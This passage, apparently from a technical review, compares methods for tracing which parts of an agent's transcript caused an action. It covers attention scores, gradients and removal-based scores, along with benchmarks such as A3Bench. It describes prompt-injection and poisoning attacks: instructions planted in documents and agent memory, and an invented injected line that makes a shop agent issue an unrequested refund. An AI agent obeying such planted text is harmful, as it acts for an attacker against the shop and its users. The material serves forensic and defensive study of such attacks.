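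AttnTrace also computes the scores on random parts of the context. It draws 30 samples, each with 40% of the texts, and adds up each text's scores over the samples that contain it. The sampling is meant for cases where several texts could each have produced the output alone. These texts share the attention, so each gets a larger share in a sample that contains fewer of them. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the highest weight that any token in a group of *m* important tokens can get. If the tokens have identical keys, the bound is 1/m, so with five of them none can get more than 0.2. In a test with a constant context length, the highest weight fell as the number of malicious texts rose.

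As written, the formula divides by 30, not by the number of samples that contained the text. Two texts that get equal attention when they appear can therefore get different scores by chance. For example, a text that appears in 15 samples gets 1.67 times the score of one that appears in 9.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on two kinds of attack. In one, they inserted a malicious instruction into a long text at five random places. In the other, five false documents were among 50 that a search had returned. Each method named five texts, and precision is the share of these that were malicious. The results below are for Qwen-2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on one set of questions per attack:

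| Method | Instructions: precision | Seconds | False documents: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.57 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| AT2 (learned head weights) | 0.73 | 2.4 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| AttnTrace | 0.93 | 20.1 | 0.99 | 7.1 |
| Each text on its own | 0.93 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.25 | 190.0 | 0.43 | 26.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 373.5 | 0.89 | 127.0 |

TracLLM searches the context by combining several removal scores. AttnTrace matched or beat it in about an eighteenth of the time. But the much simpler method of giving the model one text at a time was as precise as AttnTrace at finding planted instructions, and five times as fast. AttnTrace had a clearer advantage when Wang and colleagues split an instruction into two parts that work only together. Its precision was 0.78 on these split instructions, compared with 0.33 for RAGOrigin, a method built for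 search-based systems. The two methods had been equally precise on whole instructions.

AttnTrace also works with a proxy model. Using attention weights from Llama-3.1-8B, it found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the five passages it identified, GPT-5 stopped giving the attacker's answer. In a test on agents with malicious texts in their memory, AttnTrace found between 94% and 100% of those texts, and removing the texts it identified cut the attack's success rate from at least 76% to at most 7%.

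None of these results shows whether AttnTrace works equally well at every position. Wang and colleagues placed the instructions at random positions in the main tests and at the end of the context in their strongest attack, and they don't break the results down by position. An overall precision of 0.95 could mean 0.95 everywhere, or 1.00 in the outer thirds and 0.85 in the middle third.

The design also doesn't correct for position. Unless the method reorders the texts, the last one stays last in every sample that includes it. Sampling sometimes separates a carrier, such as the agent's note, from its origin, the injected line. With eight components, each sample keeps three, so 71% of the samples with the line lack the note. The same share of samples with the note lack the line, so neither gains an advantage. Samples with the note but not the line also contain an agent's decision without the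 text that prompted it.

### AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. A component's score is

s = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · a_lh

where a_lh is the total weight that head *h* of layer *l* puts on the component, averaged over the action's tokens, and θ_lh is a number learned for that head. Plain averaging is the case in which all the θ are equal, and AT2 starts its training from there.

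The training data come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered versions, hiding each token of the context with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it. They recorded how likely the model was to give its original response to each version. Then they adjusted the θ until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlated as well as possible with those results. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but it is done only once. If the software has not saved the attention weights, AT2 can recompute the ones it needs in less than half the time of a single pass.

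Averaging did fairly well for Llama-3.1-8B and badly for Phi-3.5-mini. When Phi answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. Averaging may work worse for Phi because its large learned θ values are mostly in the middle layers, while Llama's are spread across the network.

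Averaging across heads can fail when only a few of them are useful. Suppose 5% of heads put 0.5 of their weight on the true cause and 0.01 on the latest component, while the other 95% put 0.01 on the cause and 0.04 on the latest component. The average is 0.035 for the cause and 0.039 for the latest component, so averaging ranks the wrong component higher. If θ is near zero for the uninformative heads, the cause scores much higher than the latest component.

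Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with a method that fits new scores for each example by removing sources from it, and found that this method needed at least 32 passes per example to match AT2. AT2 beat both plain averaging of attention weights and gradients, and it did almost as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on examples of the task. It also worked when the sources included a reasoning model's own intermediate thoughts, which resemble an agent's notes more than retrieved documents do.

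Wang and colleagues report less favourable results for AT2. On Qwen-2-7B, it was more precise than plain averaging at finding planted instructions, but no better at finding false documents on one set of questions and slightly worse on two others. They suggest that the important heads differ between tasks. The two groups also evaluated the scores differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores predict the effect of removing text, while Wang and colleagues checked whether they find the malicious texts.

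### What learned head weights can and cannot correct

AT2 can correct a position bias that comes from particular heads. If some heads always attend to the opening marker or the latest tokens, their attention won't predict the effect of removing text, and training can push their θ towards zero.

AT2 has more trouble with a head that responds to both content and position, because it multiplies the head's attention by the same θ at every distance. If all the useful heads give a cause at distance 6 half the weight of an equally influential one at distance 1, the score will have the same imbalance whatever the θ are. Training can correct this only if other useful heads give more weight to the distant cause.

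AT2 can also learn a bias from its training data. If the influential text comes last in most of the examples, a head that always attends to the end will predict the effect of removal quite well, and training will give it a large θ. In the refund run, that head would credit the order number lookup. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' general training set for this task had prompts of at most 10,000 characters, far shorter than many agent transcripts, so there is little reason to assume that the θ learned from it will work for causes thousands of tokens back. Chen and colleagues could have tested this on their benchmark of more than 1,300 annotated agent runs, but their reference results cover only incremental scoring and leave-one-out.

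Even balanced data of this kind would train AT2 to predict direct effects, because the removals hide text but leave the later steps unchanged. In the refund run, even if AT2 predicted the effects of these removals perfectly, it would still score the agent's note about ten times as high as the injected line.

Investigators could train on reruns instead, but 64,000 runs of an agent would take much more computation than 64,000 passes through a model. The information might still be missing from AT2's inputs, because AT2 uses only the rows of the target action, and the weights that connect the agent's note to the injected line are in the rows of the note.

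## Gradients as evidence

An attention score for the refund uses only the attention weights from the action's tokens to the transcript, so it leaves out most of what the model did with the text. A gradient measures how sensitive the action's log-likelihood is to tiny changes in an earlier token, and it takes the whole computation into account. But gradients also have position effects, which vary with the model, the text and the formula that turns the gradient into a score.

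### Four scores from one derivative

A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, usually thousands of them. For this example, let the injected line and the order number lookup each have a single number, *x* = 3 for the line and *y* = 1 for the lookup. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the refund is

f = 2 · min(x, 1) + 0.5 · y

The injected line adds 2 to *f*, but increasing *x* beyond 1 has no further effect. Setting *x* to 0 would lower *f* by 2, and setting *y* to 0 would lower it by 0.5, so a good score should rank the injected line first.

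**Plain gradient.** The score is the length of the gradient vector for token *i*, whose embedding is e_i:

g_i = ‖∂f/∂e_i‖

At *x* = 3 the function is flat, so the injected line scores 0 and the lookup scores 0.5. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length gives the largest effect a small change of fixed size to the token could have.

**Gradient times input.** This multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

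s_i = e_i · ∂f/∂e_i

The line scores 3 × 0 = 0 and the lookup scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Unlike the plain gradient, this score can be negative.

**Integrated gradients.** Here the embeddings move in a straight line from a baseline *b*, usually all zeros, to their actual values, and the method averages the gradient along the way:

s_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e_i (b + α(e − b)) dα

The gradient for *x* is 2 over the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the line scores 3 × 2/3 = 2. The lookup scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 2.5, which is how much f rises from the baseline to the real input.

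**Layer conductance.** This applies the same idea inside the network. For position *s* in a given layer, with hidden values h_d,

C(s) = Σ_d ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_d) · (∂h_d/∂α) dα

Suppose by some layer the model has copied the injected line's signal into the lookup's position. The line's position now holds min(x, 1), the lookup's position holds 0.5y + min(x, 1), and f is their sum. Between baseline and input, the two values rise by 1 and 1.5, which are their conductance scores. The lookup's position ranks first, although the lookup's own text contributed only 0.5 of its score. Conductance is assigned to the position that holds the information at that layer, which can be later in the transcript than the text the information came from.

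### What a gradient includes and what it misses

A gradient at the input adds up the contributions of every route through the layers, including those through the tokens of the agent's note. It also accounts for the value vectors, the residual connections and the non-attention parts of each layer, so the attention that collects on the opening marker does not count as influence by itself.

All these routes lie within one pass through a fixed transcript, so gradients estimate direct effects. The plain gradient estimates only the effects of very small changes.

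This matters when either of two texts, such as the injected line and the agent's note, would have led to the refund on its own. A small change to either may then have no effect, and both can score near zero. Integrated gradients often help, as in the example above, but the result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of *x* = 1 instead of 0, the injected line would score 0 again. A baseline of zeros also doesn't correspond to any text, so part of the path runs through inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

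The plain gradient also has no sign. The shop's system prompt discourages the refund, and strengthening it would make the refund much less likely. Because this effect is large, the prompt can score highly as a "cause" of the refund.

The probability of the action also distorts gradients. When a model chooses between two tokens, the gradient of the log-likelihood equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits, where p is the probability of the chosen token and logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If the refund tool's name has a probability of 0.99 and a digit of the order number has 0.9, the factors are 0.01 and 0.1. The digit then counts ten times as much as the choice of tool, which shifts credit towards component 8. For a single output token, the factor is the same for every earlier component and doesn't change their ranking, but an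 action contains many tokens, and the factor differs between them.

### How the profile changes through the layers

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used conductance to measure the importance of each position in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts, one word at a time, and had the models predict the next word. Every word they counted appeared once in each of the ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from the positions holding different words.

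In the early layers, the last two words received roughly 30% to 40% of the importance, whereas an even split would have given them 20%. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer the last word had almost all of the importance. The first two words had a smaller peak in the early layers, over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo and lower in Phi-2. This peak weakened in later layers.

Much of the growth with depth comes from the architecture rather than from an increasing bias toward recent text. A model predicts the next word from the last position's final representation alone. Anything that earlier text contributes must therefore reach that position by the final layer, and conductance then credits it to that position, as it did with the lookup in the example. To find which component mattered, an investigator should use scores from the input, where each position still contains only its own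 text.

Rahimi and colleagues also shuffled the words of one story. The profiles barely changed, with correlations above 0.99 in every model, and they conclude that the profiles come from the model, not the content. But when one position dominates, two profiles can differ elsewhere and still correlate highly. For example, a profile might have 0.70 on the last word, 0.06 on the first and 0.03 on each of the others. If the small peak moved from the first word to the fifth, the old and new profiles would still have a correlation of 0.998. This objection is weaker for the early layers, where the profiles are flatter.

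Investigators could not use even a stable average to correct for position bias in agent transcripts. The windows were ten words long, or fifty in a check on two of the texts, and many tool outputs are longer than that. The dip in the middle was deeper at fifty words. Rahimi and colleagues also left out code and other rigidly formatted text, which fills many tool outputs. They found that the profile depends on the type of word. The bias toward late positions was stronger for words such as "the" and "of", while nouns and verbs kept more importance in early positions.

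### Longer texts and other models

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured plain gradients in longer inputs. At 2,048 tokens, the average profiles still had peaks at both ends, though the size of the peaks varied between models. They also compared gradients with blanking out tokens, using 256-token inputs. The average distance between the two methods' profiles was 0.06, where 0 means identical, and no model's average exceeded 0.10. This is some evidence that the peaks aren't specific to gradients. But these are averages over many texts, and two methods can agree on average while ranking the components of one transcript differently.

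Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and compared an untrained Qwen2 model with the trained one. The trained model kept the U-shape, but training added sharp spikes in the gradient at the boundaries between excerpts. An agent's transcript has a boundary at every message and tool output. If similar spikes occur there, they will inflate the per-token average of a short component, because a larger share of its tokens is near a boundary.

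In other studies, the gradient profile did not match the model's behaviour. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The models' performance fell steadily as the relevant examples moved away from the masked word, but their gradients were U-shaped. An investigator using the gradients would have expected early examples to help more than they did.

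A strong position bias in the gradients can also match a model's real preference. *PosIR* (2026) examined models that turn documents into embeddings for search, using 3,131 pairs of queries and long documents with the relevant passage near the middle. The gradients in Qwen3-Embedding-8B had an extreme peak at the very beginning. This model also retrieves documents better when the relevant text comes early, so the peak may reflect a real fault in the model, in which case correcting for it would hide that fault.

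A preference for recent text is sometimes right. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Llama 3.2 continued two kinds of number series. The gradients concentrated on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one when the series was chaotic, but on later values when it was a random walk. Once the latest value of a random walk is known, older values add no information about the next one, so a method that spread credit evenly across them would be wrong.

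### The formula can change the answer

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, computed gradient scores for words in a chapter of *Harry Potter*, with up to 736 words of context. They mainly compared what language models use to predict the next word with what helps to predict a reader's brain activity from the same models. For next-word prediction, the words in the smallest set that made up 60% of the total attribution clustered most strongly at the end of the context, with a smaller peak at the beginning. The words that made up the top 10% were concentrated much more strongly in recent text. A report that lists only the few highest-scoring words will therefore show more recency than one that also includes the many lower-scoring words.

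The choice of gradient method changed some of these profiles. For Mamba-1.4B, a model without attention, integrated gradients showed only the peak at the end. Gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages over copies of the input with random noise added, also showed the peak at the beginning. Llama3.2-1B had an odd series of peaks and dips with integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not with SmoothGrad. These differences came from the scoring method, since the model and text stayed the same in each comparison.

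The position profile of attributions also depends on what is being explained. When Proietti and colleagues explained predictions of brain activity instead of the next word, attributions for most models had a weaker peak at the beginning and a broader cluster near the end. In an agent run, there is no reason to expect attributions for the choice of tool to have the same position profile as those for the digits of an order number.

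### Six methods on data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to isolate the part of position bias that comes from the attribution method. They trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of about 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried information about the label. The classifiers performed at chance level. Kamp and colleagues then recorded which position each of six attribution methods ranked first. An unbiased method should rank each position first equally often.

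They measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. These are the results for two of the methods, with ten training runs behind each number:

| Random sequences of | BERT, plain gradient | BERT, integrated gradients | ModernBERT, plain gradient | ModernBERT, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noun, a determiner and full stops | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
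| Unique punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The plain gradient was the most biased of the six methods in most settings. Its worst result, 0.66, came from a strong bias towards the start of the sequence. But the same method on the same type of model had almost no position bias in sequences where every punctuation mark was different. A correction fitted to the full stops and commas would have created a bias in those sequences.

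In a second experiment, the classifiers learned a real task, deciding whether a text described causes and effects, and scored above 0.98 out of 1. Each text had three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders so that the strongest signal came equally often first, second and last. For BERT, the methods tended to assign more importance to the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal language. For ModernBERT, they spread importance more evenly overall but gave conflicting results on the positive examples.

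Kamp and colleagues attribute these biases to the methods, reasoning that all six would otherwise agree on the same model. But a single model could respond differently to each method, because one measures small changes and another removes whole words. In the second experiment, BERT itself might also rely more on the last sentence, which an even baseline would count as bias in the method. The experiments do show that the direction and size of the bias can change with the model, the method and the data. The particular biases are unlikely to carry over to agents, because BERT models read text in both directions, without the causal mask of the models behind agents.

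Two common checks remove text and measure how much the classifier's output changes. On the random data, both gave scores close to zero for every method because the classifiers had not learned to rely on any of the text. The checks therefore did not detect the strong bias of the plain gradient.

### A3Bench and its gradient score

Liu and colleagues applied gradients to agent transcripts in A3Bench, their benchmark of 1,396 audit questions. There are four kinds of question: which policy an action is based on, where a value in the action came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action. GPT-4.1 produced the runs for 1,141 of the questions, and Qwen3.5-9B produced the rest. A typical history has about 23 steps, and the source is typically five steps before the action.

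Their method explains a difference between two actions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, had used a similar contrast between a wrong output token and the correct one, with a different way of passing credit back through the layers. They found it informative in some failures but "not universally applicable". Liu and colleagues build the contrast from the auditor's question, in five steps:

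1. They give a proxy model the transcript and ask which action should come next, the one the agent took or an alternative. For a question about the order number in the refund run, the alternative would be to act without committing to an order number.
2. They take the logit of the recorded action's letter, A or B, minus the logit of the other letter. Then they swap the letters, repeat the calculation and average the two margins: J = ½(M_A + M_B).
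3. For each token they add up the absolute values of its gradient: a_i = ‖∂J/∂e_i‖₁.
4. They multiply this by a factor for how closely the token resembles the words of the question: w_i = a_i · exp(R_i/τ). Here R_i is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and τ sets how much the similarity counts.
5. They add up the token scores in each component and divide by the square root of its number of tokens: σ_j = (1/√n_j) · Σ w_i.

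Using logits avoids the factor (1 − p), which shrinks the gradient when the model is confident. However, the result explains the proxy's answer to a multiple-choice question, and that answer might depend on different text than the agent's original decision did. Swapping the answer letters cancels a preference for A or B but not a preference for early or late parts of the transcript.

The factor in step 4 can be large. Raising the similarity by 0.2 multiplies the score by 7.4 when τ = 0.1, the value chosen for two of the proxies, but by only 1.2 when τ = 1, the value chosen for the third.

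The square root reduces the advantage of long components without removing it. If every token had the same background score, a 1,000-token system prompt would have 50 times the sum of a 20-token lookup before step 5 and about 7 times as much after it. The remaining difference can look like a preference for early text. For policy questions, Liu and colleagues limit the problem by scoring passages of the system prompt separately.

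### Which parts of the score help

Liu and colleagues started from the plain gradient of the action's log-likelihood and added the parts one at a time. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled source, which is 1 if the source always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on:

| Score | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
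| With square-root normalisation | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| With the contrast from the question | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| With similarity to the question | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Normalising for length helped two proxies and hurt the third, Qwen, so whether it helps depends on the model. The contrast improved all three by 9 to 13 points. Adding similarity to the question improved the ranking of sources a little further but slightly worsened the ranking of the steps between the source and the action.

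Another experiment gives some evidence that the full method doesn't merely follow position. Liu and colleagues kept the transcript and action fixed and changed only the question. In 40 runs with questions of different kinds, the original source had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.671 with the right question and 0.355 with a question about something else. With that other question, its own source had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.695. A rule based only on position would have produced the same ranking for both questions. The method could still have a moderate position bias that applies to every question, and the results don't include a breakdown by distance that would reveal it.

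### Comparison with removal methods

Liu and colleagues compared their method with three others on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's runs: leave-one-out, incremental scoring (which they call PrefixDelta), and ContextCite. ContextCite removes random sets of components and fits a score to each component. Hit@3 is the share of cases in which the labelled source is among the top three.

| Proxy | Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
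|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ContextCite | 0.424 | 0.578 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.452 | 0.624 |
| | Incremental scoring | 0.259 | 0.572 |
| | Gradient method | 0.378 | 0.709 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | ContextCite | 0.376 | 0.543 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.325 | 0.508 |
| | Incremental scoring | 0.001 | 0.419 |
| | Gradient method | 0.573 | 0.771 |
| SmolLM3-3B | ContextCite | 0.369 | 0.551 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.343 | 0.520 |
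| | Incremental scoring | 0.065 | 0.512 |
| | Gradient method | 0.535 | 0.749 |

The gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while the other methods need 41 to 64 forward passes. It had the best Hit@3 throughout and the best Hit@1 on two proxies, but it is the only method that uses the auditor's question. A fairer comparison of gradients with removal uses the normalised gradient from the ablation, which leaves out the question. Gradients then did better on Granite and SmolLM3, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.551 and 0.572, compared with 0.493 and 0.496 for ContextCite. They did much worse on Qwen, scoring 0.370 compared with 0.564 for leave-one-out.

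The strangest result in the table is the Hit@1 of 0.001 for incremental scoring on Granite, or one correct answer in 1,041. With about 40 candidates per question, random guessing would get about 26 right. Yet the source was among the top three in 42% of cases, so the ranking contained useful information. Something that is almost never the source probably ranked first nearly every time.

Liu and colleagues don't report which component it was. The opening of the transcript is a plausible candidate, because a model with no text in its context gives any particular action a very low probability, and the first text added can raise this sharply. The component just before the action is less likely, because it is sometimes the labelled source. In one of their published examples, the user names a reservation and a new cabin class immediately before the agent makes the change. If one fixed position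 did rank first, excluding it would improve the ranking, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

### What the labels mean

The labels in A3Bench, which GPT-5.6 proposed and people reviewed, record where something first appears in the visible transcript and how later steps pass it on. Liu and colleagues distinguish tracing this path from finding causes inside the acting model. A high score is evidence only that a method finds the visible origin.

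When the method picked a later use of the ZIP code 77242 instead of its first appearance, the answer was wrong for an auditor who wanted the origin, but the model may well have copied the digits from that later use. In that case, the gradient correctly identified a direct effect. Because the labels always mark the first relevant appearance as correct, a preference for recent text is scored as an error even where the acting model has the same preference.

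The similarity factor can't distinguish between such repeated values. It uses each token's embedding before the model processes any context, so the same digits get the same factor wherever they appear. The attribution then depends on the gradient and the length of each component, and a bias towards either end of the transcript could change which mention is favoured.

Liu and colleagues' complete system combines the three proxies. If all three rank the same component first, that is the answer. Otherwise a slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, chooses from their top three candidates. It found the source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models they prompted with the full transcript. The gap is small enough for the 95% confidence intervals to overlap, and the results differ widely by type of question:

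| Question | Three proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 0.859 | 0.543 |
| Earlier failure | 0.416 | 0.222 |
| Origin of a value | 0.365 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe action | 0.948 | 0.988 |

An investigator tracing injected text would have done well with either. For tracing a copied order number, the gradient system was much worse.

### Mistaking the proxy's bias for the agent's

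In the comparison above, GPT-4.1's transcripts were fixed and only the proxy changed. The Hit@1 of incremental scoring still moved from 0.001 to 0.065 to 0.259, and those differences can't come from the agent. An investigator who used Granite alone and found that one part of the transcript nearly always ranked first could easily have concluded that GPT-4.1 relied heavily on that part.

A proxy that does well on the benchmark, even one that locates sources better than the agent does, may still have a different position preference from the agent. The benchmark scores proxies on finding the visible origin, and a proxy can do this without using the transcript as the agent did. Some proxies do outperform the agent at this task, but that is not evidence that they share its position preference.

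Using several proxies helps only in part. Differences between their profiles come at least partly from the proxies themselves, and agreement may reflect a shared bias, since all three are transformers with a causal mask and residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured gradient peaks at both ends of the input in models including the base version of SmolLM3-3B. In Liu and colleagues' system, unanimous choices were right 77% of the time, but agreement was less reliable on questions about the origin of values. When they used the larger model's answer for every such question, even where the proxies agreed, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 45.1%.

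To separate the two biases, an investigator has to measure them on different models. The filler test measures the proxy's background score at each distance. To measure the agent's own preference, the investigator has to give the acting model versions of the transcript with the same relevant text in different places and record how often it takes the action, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. If that rate stays the same while the proxy's scores rise towards the end of the transcript, the bias comes from the proxy or the scoring method.

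## Removing text while the rest of the transcript stays fixed

An investigator who wants to know whether the delivery notes led to the refund can delete them and have the model score the refund again. If the refund becomes much less likely, the model was relying on the notes. This method needs only the probabilities of the action's tokens, not attention weights or gradients, and the result is easy to explain. But a transcript often contains the same reason twice, because an agent reads an instruction, writes down its plan, and then acts with both in its context. The credit the instruction gets therefore depends on which other text is present when the investigator removes it.

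### Four scores and what they cost

Let c_1, …, c_n be the components before the action. Let ℓ(S) be the log-likelihood of the recorded action when the model reads only the components in the set S, in their original order.

Leave-one-out compares the full transcript with the transcript minus one component:

s_i = ℓ(all) − ℓ(all except c_i)

It takes n + 1 calls to the model, one for the full transcript and one for each component.

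Incremental scoring adds the components in order and records each gain:

s_i = ℓ(c_1, …, c_i) − ℓ(c_1, …, c_(i−1))

This also takes n + 1 calls, including one with no transcript, but they require less computation. A model processes text from left to right, so the software can reuse its work on the first three components and process only the fourth. Deleting component 3 means reprocessing everything after it.

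Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Each source, usually a sentence, stays in the context with a probability of one half. They record the probability *p* of the original response for each random selection and fit the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_n v_n

where v_i is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight w_i is the source's score. The left-hand side, called the logit, has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit with a sum than a probability. The fit also includes a penalty, known as LASSO, that pushes most weights to zero. This suits responses that depend on only a few sources, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In one example they scored 98 sentences with 32 random removals, where leave-one-out would have needed 99 calls.

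Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine the components joining an empty context one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. In the form that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use, with log-likelihood as the measure of value, it is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_k Σ_S [ℓ(S ∪ {c_i}) − ℓ(S)] / C(n − 1, k − 1)

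where *k* runs from 1 to *n* and *S* runs over all sets of k − 1 other components. An exact answer needs ℓ for every possible set, 2^n in all. That is 256 calls for the refund run and more than 8 million for a transcript of 23 components. The usual shortcut is to draw *M* random orders, at about M · n calls. Xiao and colleagues get exact values quickly by using a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the language model, but those values then explain the classifier's predictions. In an agent's transcript, the random order should decide only which components are present. Those that are present still have to stand in their original sequence.

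The agent writes nothing new under any of these methods. Its note about the refund, when it is in the context, keeps its original wording even if the delivery notes that prompted it are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do the same within a single response. To score one statement, they keep the earlier part of the response fixed and vary only the sources. Leave-one-out therefore measures a direct effect and misses any influence that the agent has already copied into later steps. Measuring the total effect would require rerunning the agent from the point of the change.

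### The refund run in numbers

The probabilities below are invented. Each is the probability of a call to the refund tool, excluding the digits of the order number, which would otherwise dominate it. In this version of the refund run, the injected line and the agent's note can substitute for each other, whereas in the earlier examples the note mattered much more.

| What the model reads | Probability of the refund |
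|---|---|
| Components 1 and 2 | 0.01 |
| Components 1 to 3 | 0.40 |
| Components 1 to 4, and up to 7 | 0.45 |
| All eight | 0.90 |
| All except 3 | 0.88 |
| All except 4 | 0.86 |
| All except 8 | 0.45 |
| All except 3 and 4 | 0.02 |

Component 8 doubles the probability because the refund tool needs an order number, and the model is less likely to call the tool without one.

The first two columns of scores follow from these numbers. The Shapley scores also use a probability of 0.44 for the case where the model has the note but neither the delivery notes nor the order number. The Shapley calculation treats components 1 and 2 as always present and the other lookups as having no effect.

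| Component | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: delivery notes with the injected line | 3.69 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| 4: agent's note | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.93 |
| 8: order number | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Leave-one-out ranks the order number first and the injected line below the agent's note. The delivery notes contain a request for a refund and the agent's note gives a reason for it, so deleting either one has almost no effect while the other remains. Deleting both lowers the log-likelihood by 3.81, more than fifty times the sum of their separate scores.

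Incremental scoring puts the injected line first. Both methods give the order number the same score. They always give the last component the same score, because deleting it leaves the same context as stopping just before it. If they rank a cause at distance 1 differently, the difference comes entirely from the scores of the other components.

The incremental scores for components 3 to 8 add up to 4.50, which is the full rise in log-likelihood as the probability goes from 0.01 to 0.90. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.76. The line and the note jointly account for the difference of 3.74, but leave-one-out assigns it to neither of them.

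Shapley values split the gain almost equally between the line and the note, with the note slightly ahead. Half of the orderings add the note before the delivery notes, so the context contains the agent's conclusion without its source, and the note is credited with the whole gain. The formula does not account for the line having produced the note.

ContextCite's equation gives a similar result and also mispredicts the effect of a deletion. Fitted without the penalty to all eight combinations of the three components, it gives weights of 2.54 for the line, 2.71 for the note and 1.89 for the order number. It therefore predicts that deleting the delivery notes alone will lower the logit by 2.54, but the actual drop is 0.20. A sum of separate weights cannot represent two reasons when either one is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a response that depends on two sources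 whose effects nearly add up, and the equation fits that case well.

A common test of attribution scores would not reveal the error in leave-one-out if it deleted only one source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the *k* highest-scoring sources and measure how far the log-likelihood falls. They point out that no method can beat leave-one-out when *k* = 1. In the refund run, deleting leave-one-out's first choice lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69, and deleting incremental scoring's first choice lowers it by 0.02. When *k* = 2, deleting leave-one-out's top two sources, the order number and the note, lowers it by 0.81, while deleting the top two Shapley components lowers it by 3.81. An investigator who runs this test should delete sets of several sizes.

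### How order affects the credit

The leave-one-out formula treats every position alike, but position still affects the scores because an agent has had several steps to repeat something it read early on and none to repeat the last thing it read. A cause at distance 1 therefore keeps its full score, while a cause at distance 6 is scored only for the influence that no later text duplicates. The scores are correct as measures of direct effects, but biased towards recent text as measures of total effects.

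Incremental scoring has the opposite fault, and this one is built into the formula. A probability cannot exceed 1, so once the refund's probability has reached 0.40, all later components together can add at most 0.92 to the log-likelihood. None of them can match the delivery notes' score of 3.69. Suppose component 6 were a message from the customer asking for the money back, and it raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.85. It would score 0.64, even though that message alone would have justified the refund. An incident report based on these scores would blame an attacker for a refund the customer had requested.

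The same happens with repeated facts. If a customer gives an order number at the start and a lookup returns it later, the first mention gets most of the credit, even if the model copied the digits from the second.

The opening component can also score higher just because it is the first text the model reads, which may be what happened with the Granite proxy. Suppose the probability of the refund call is one in a trillion with no transcript, and adding the system prompt raises it to 0.005 because the prompt lists the tools and shows how to call them. The system prompt then scores 22.3, six times the injected line's score, even though it includes an instruction not to issue unrequested refunds.

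Investigators can start the count after the system prompt, but then they will miss cases where the system prompt is the cause. A better starting point is a neutral system prompt with the same tool descriptions. Investigators can also score the recorded action against an alternative in the same format, as Liu and colleagues did with gradients, so that most of the gain from learning the format cancels out.

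How two texts share credit depends on whether either would have been enough or the model needed both:

| Method | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Neither gets much credit | Both get full credit |
| Incremental scoring | The earlier one gets it | The later one gets it |
| Shapley values | They share it | They share it |
| Each text on its own | Both get full credit | Neither gets much credit |

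Incremental scoring doesn't always favour early text. If an early policy matters only in combination with a later lookup, the lookup gets the credit for both. The refund example also doesn't show that incremental scoring is generally better for tracing attacks. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, it did better than leave-one-out on ordinary task actions but worse on unsafe ones.

### What else changes when text disappears

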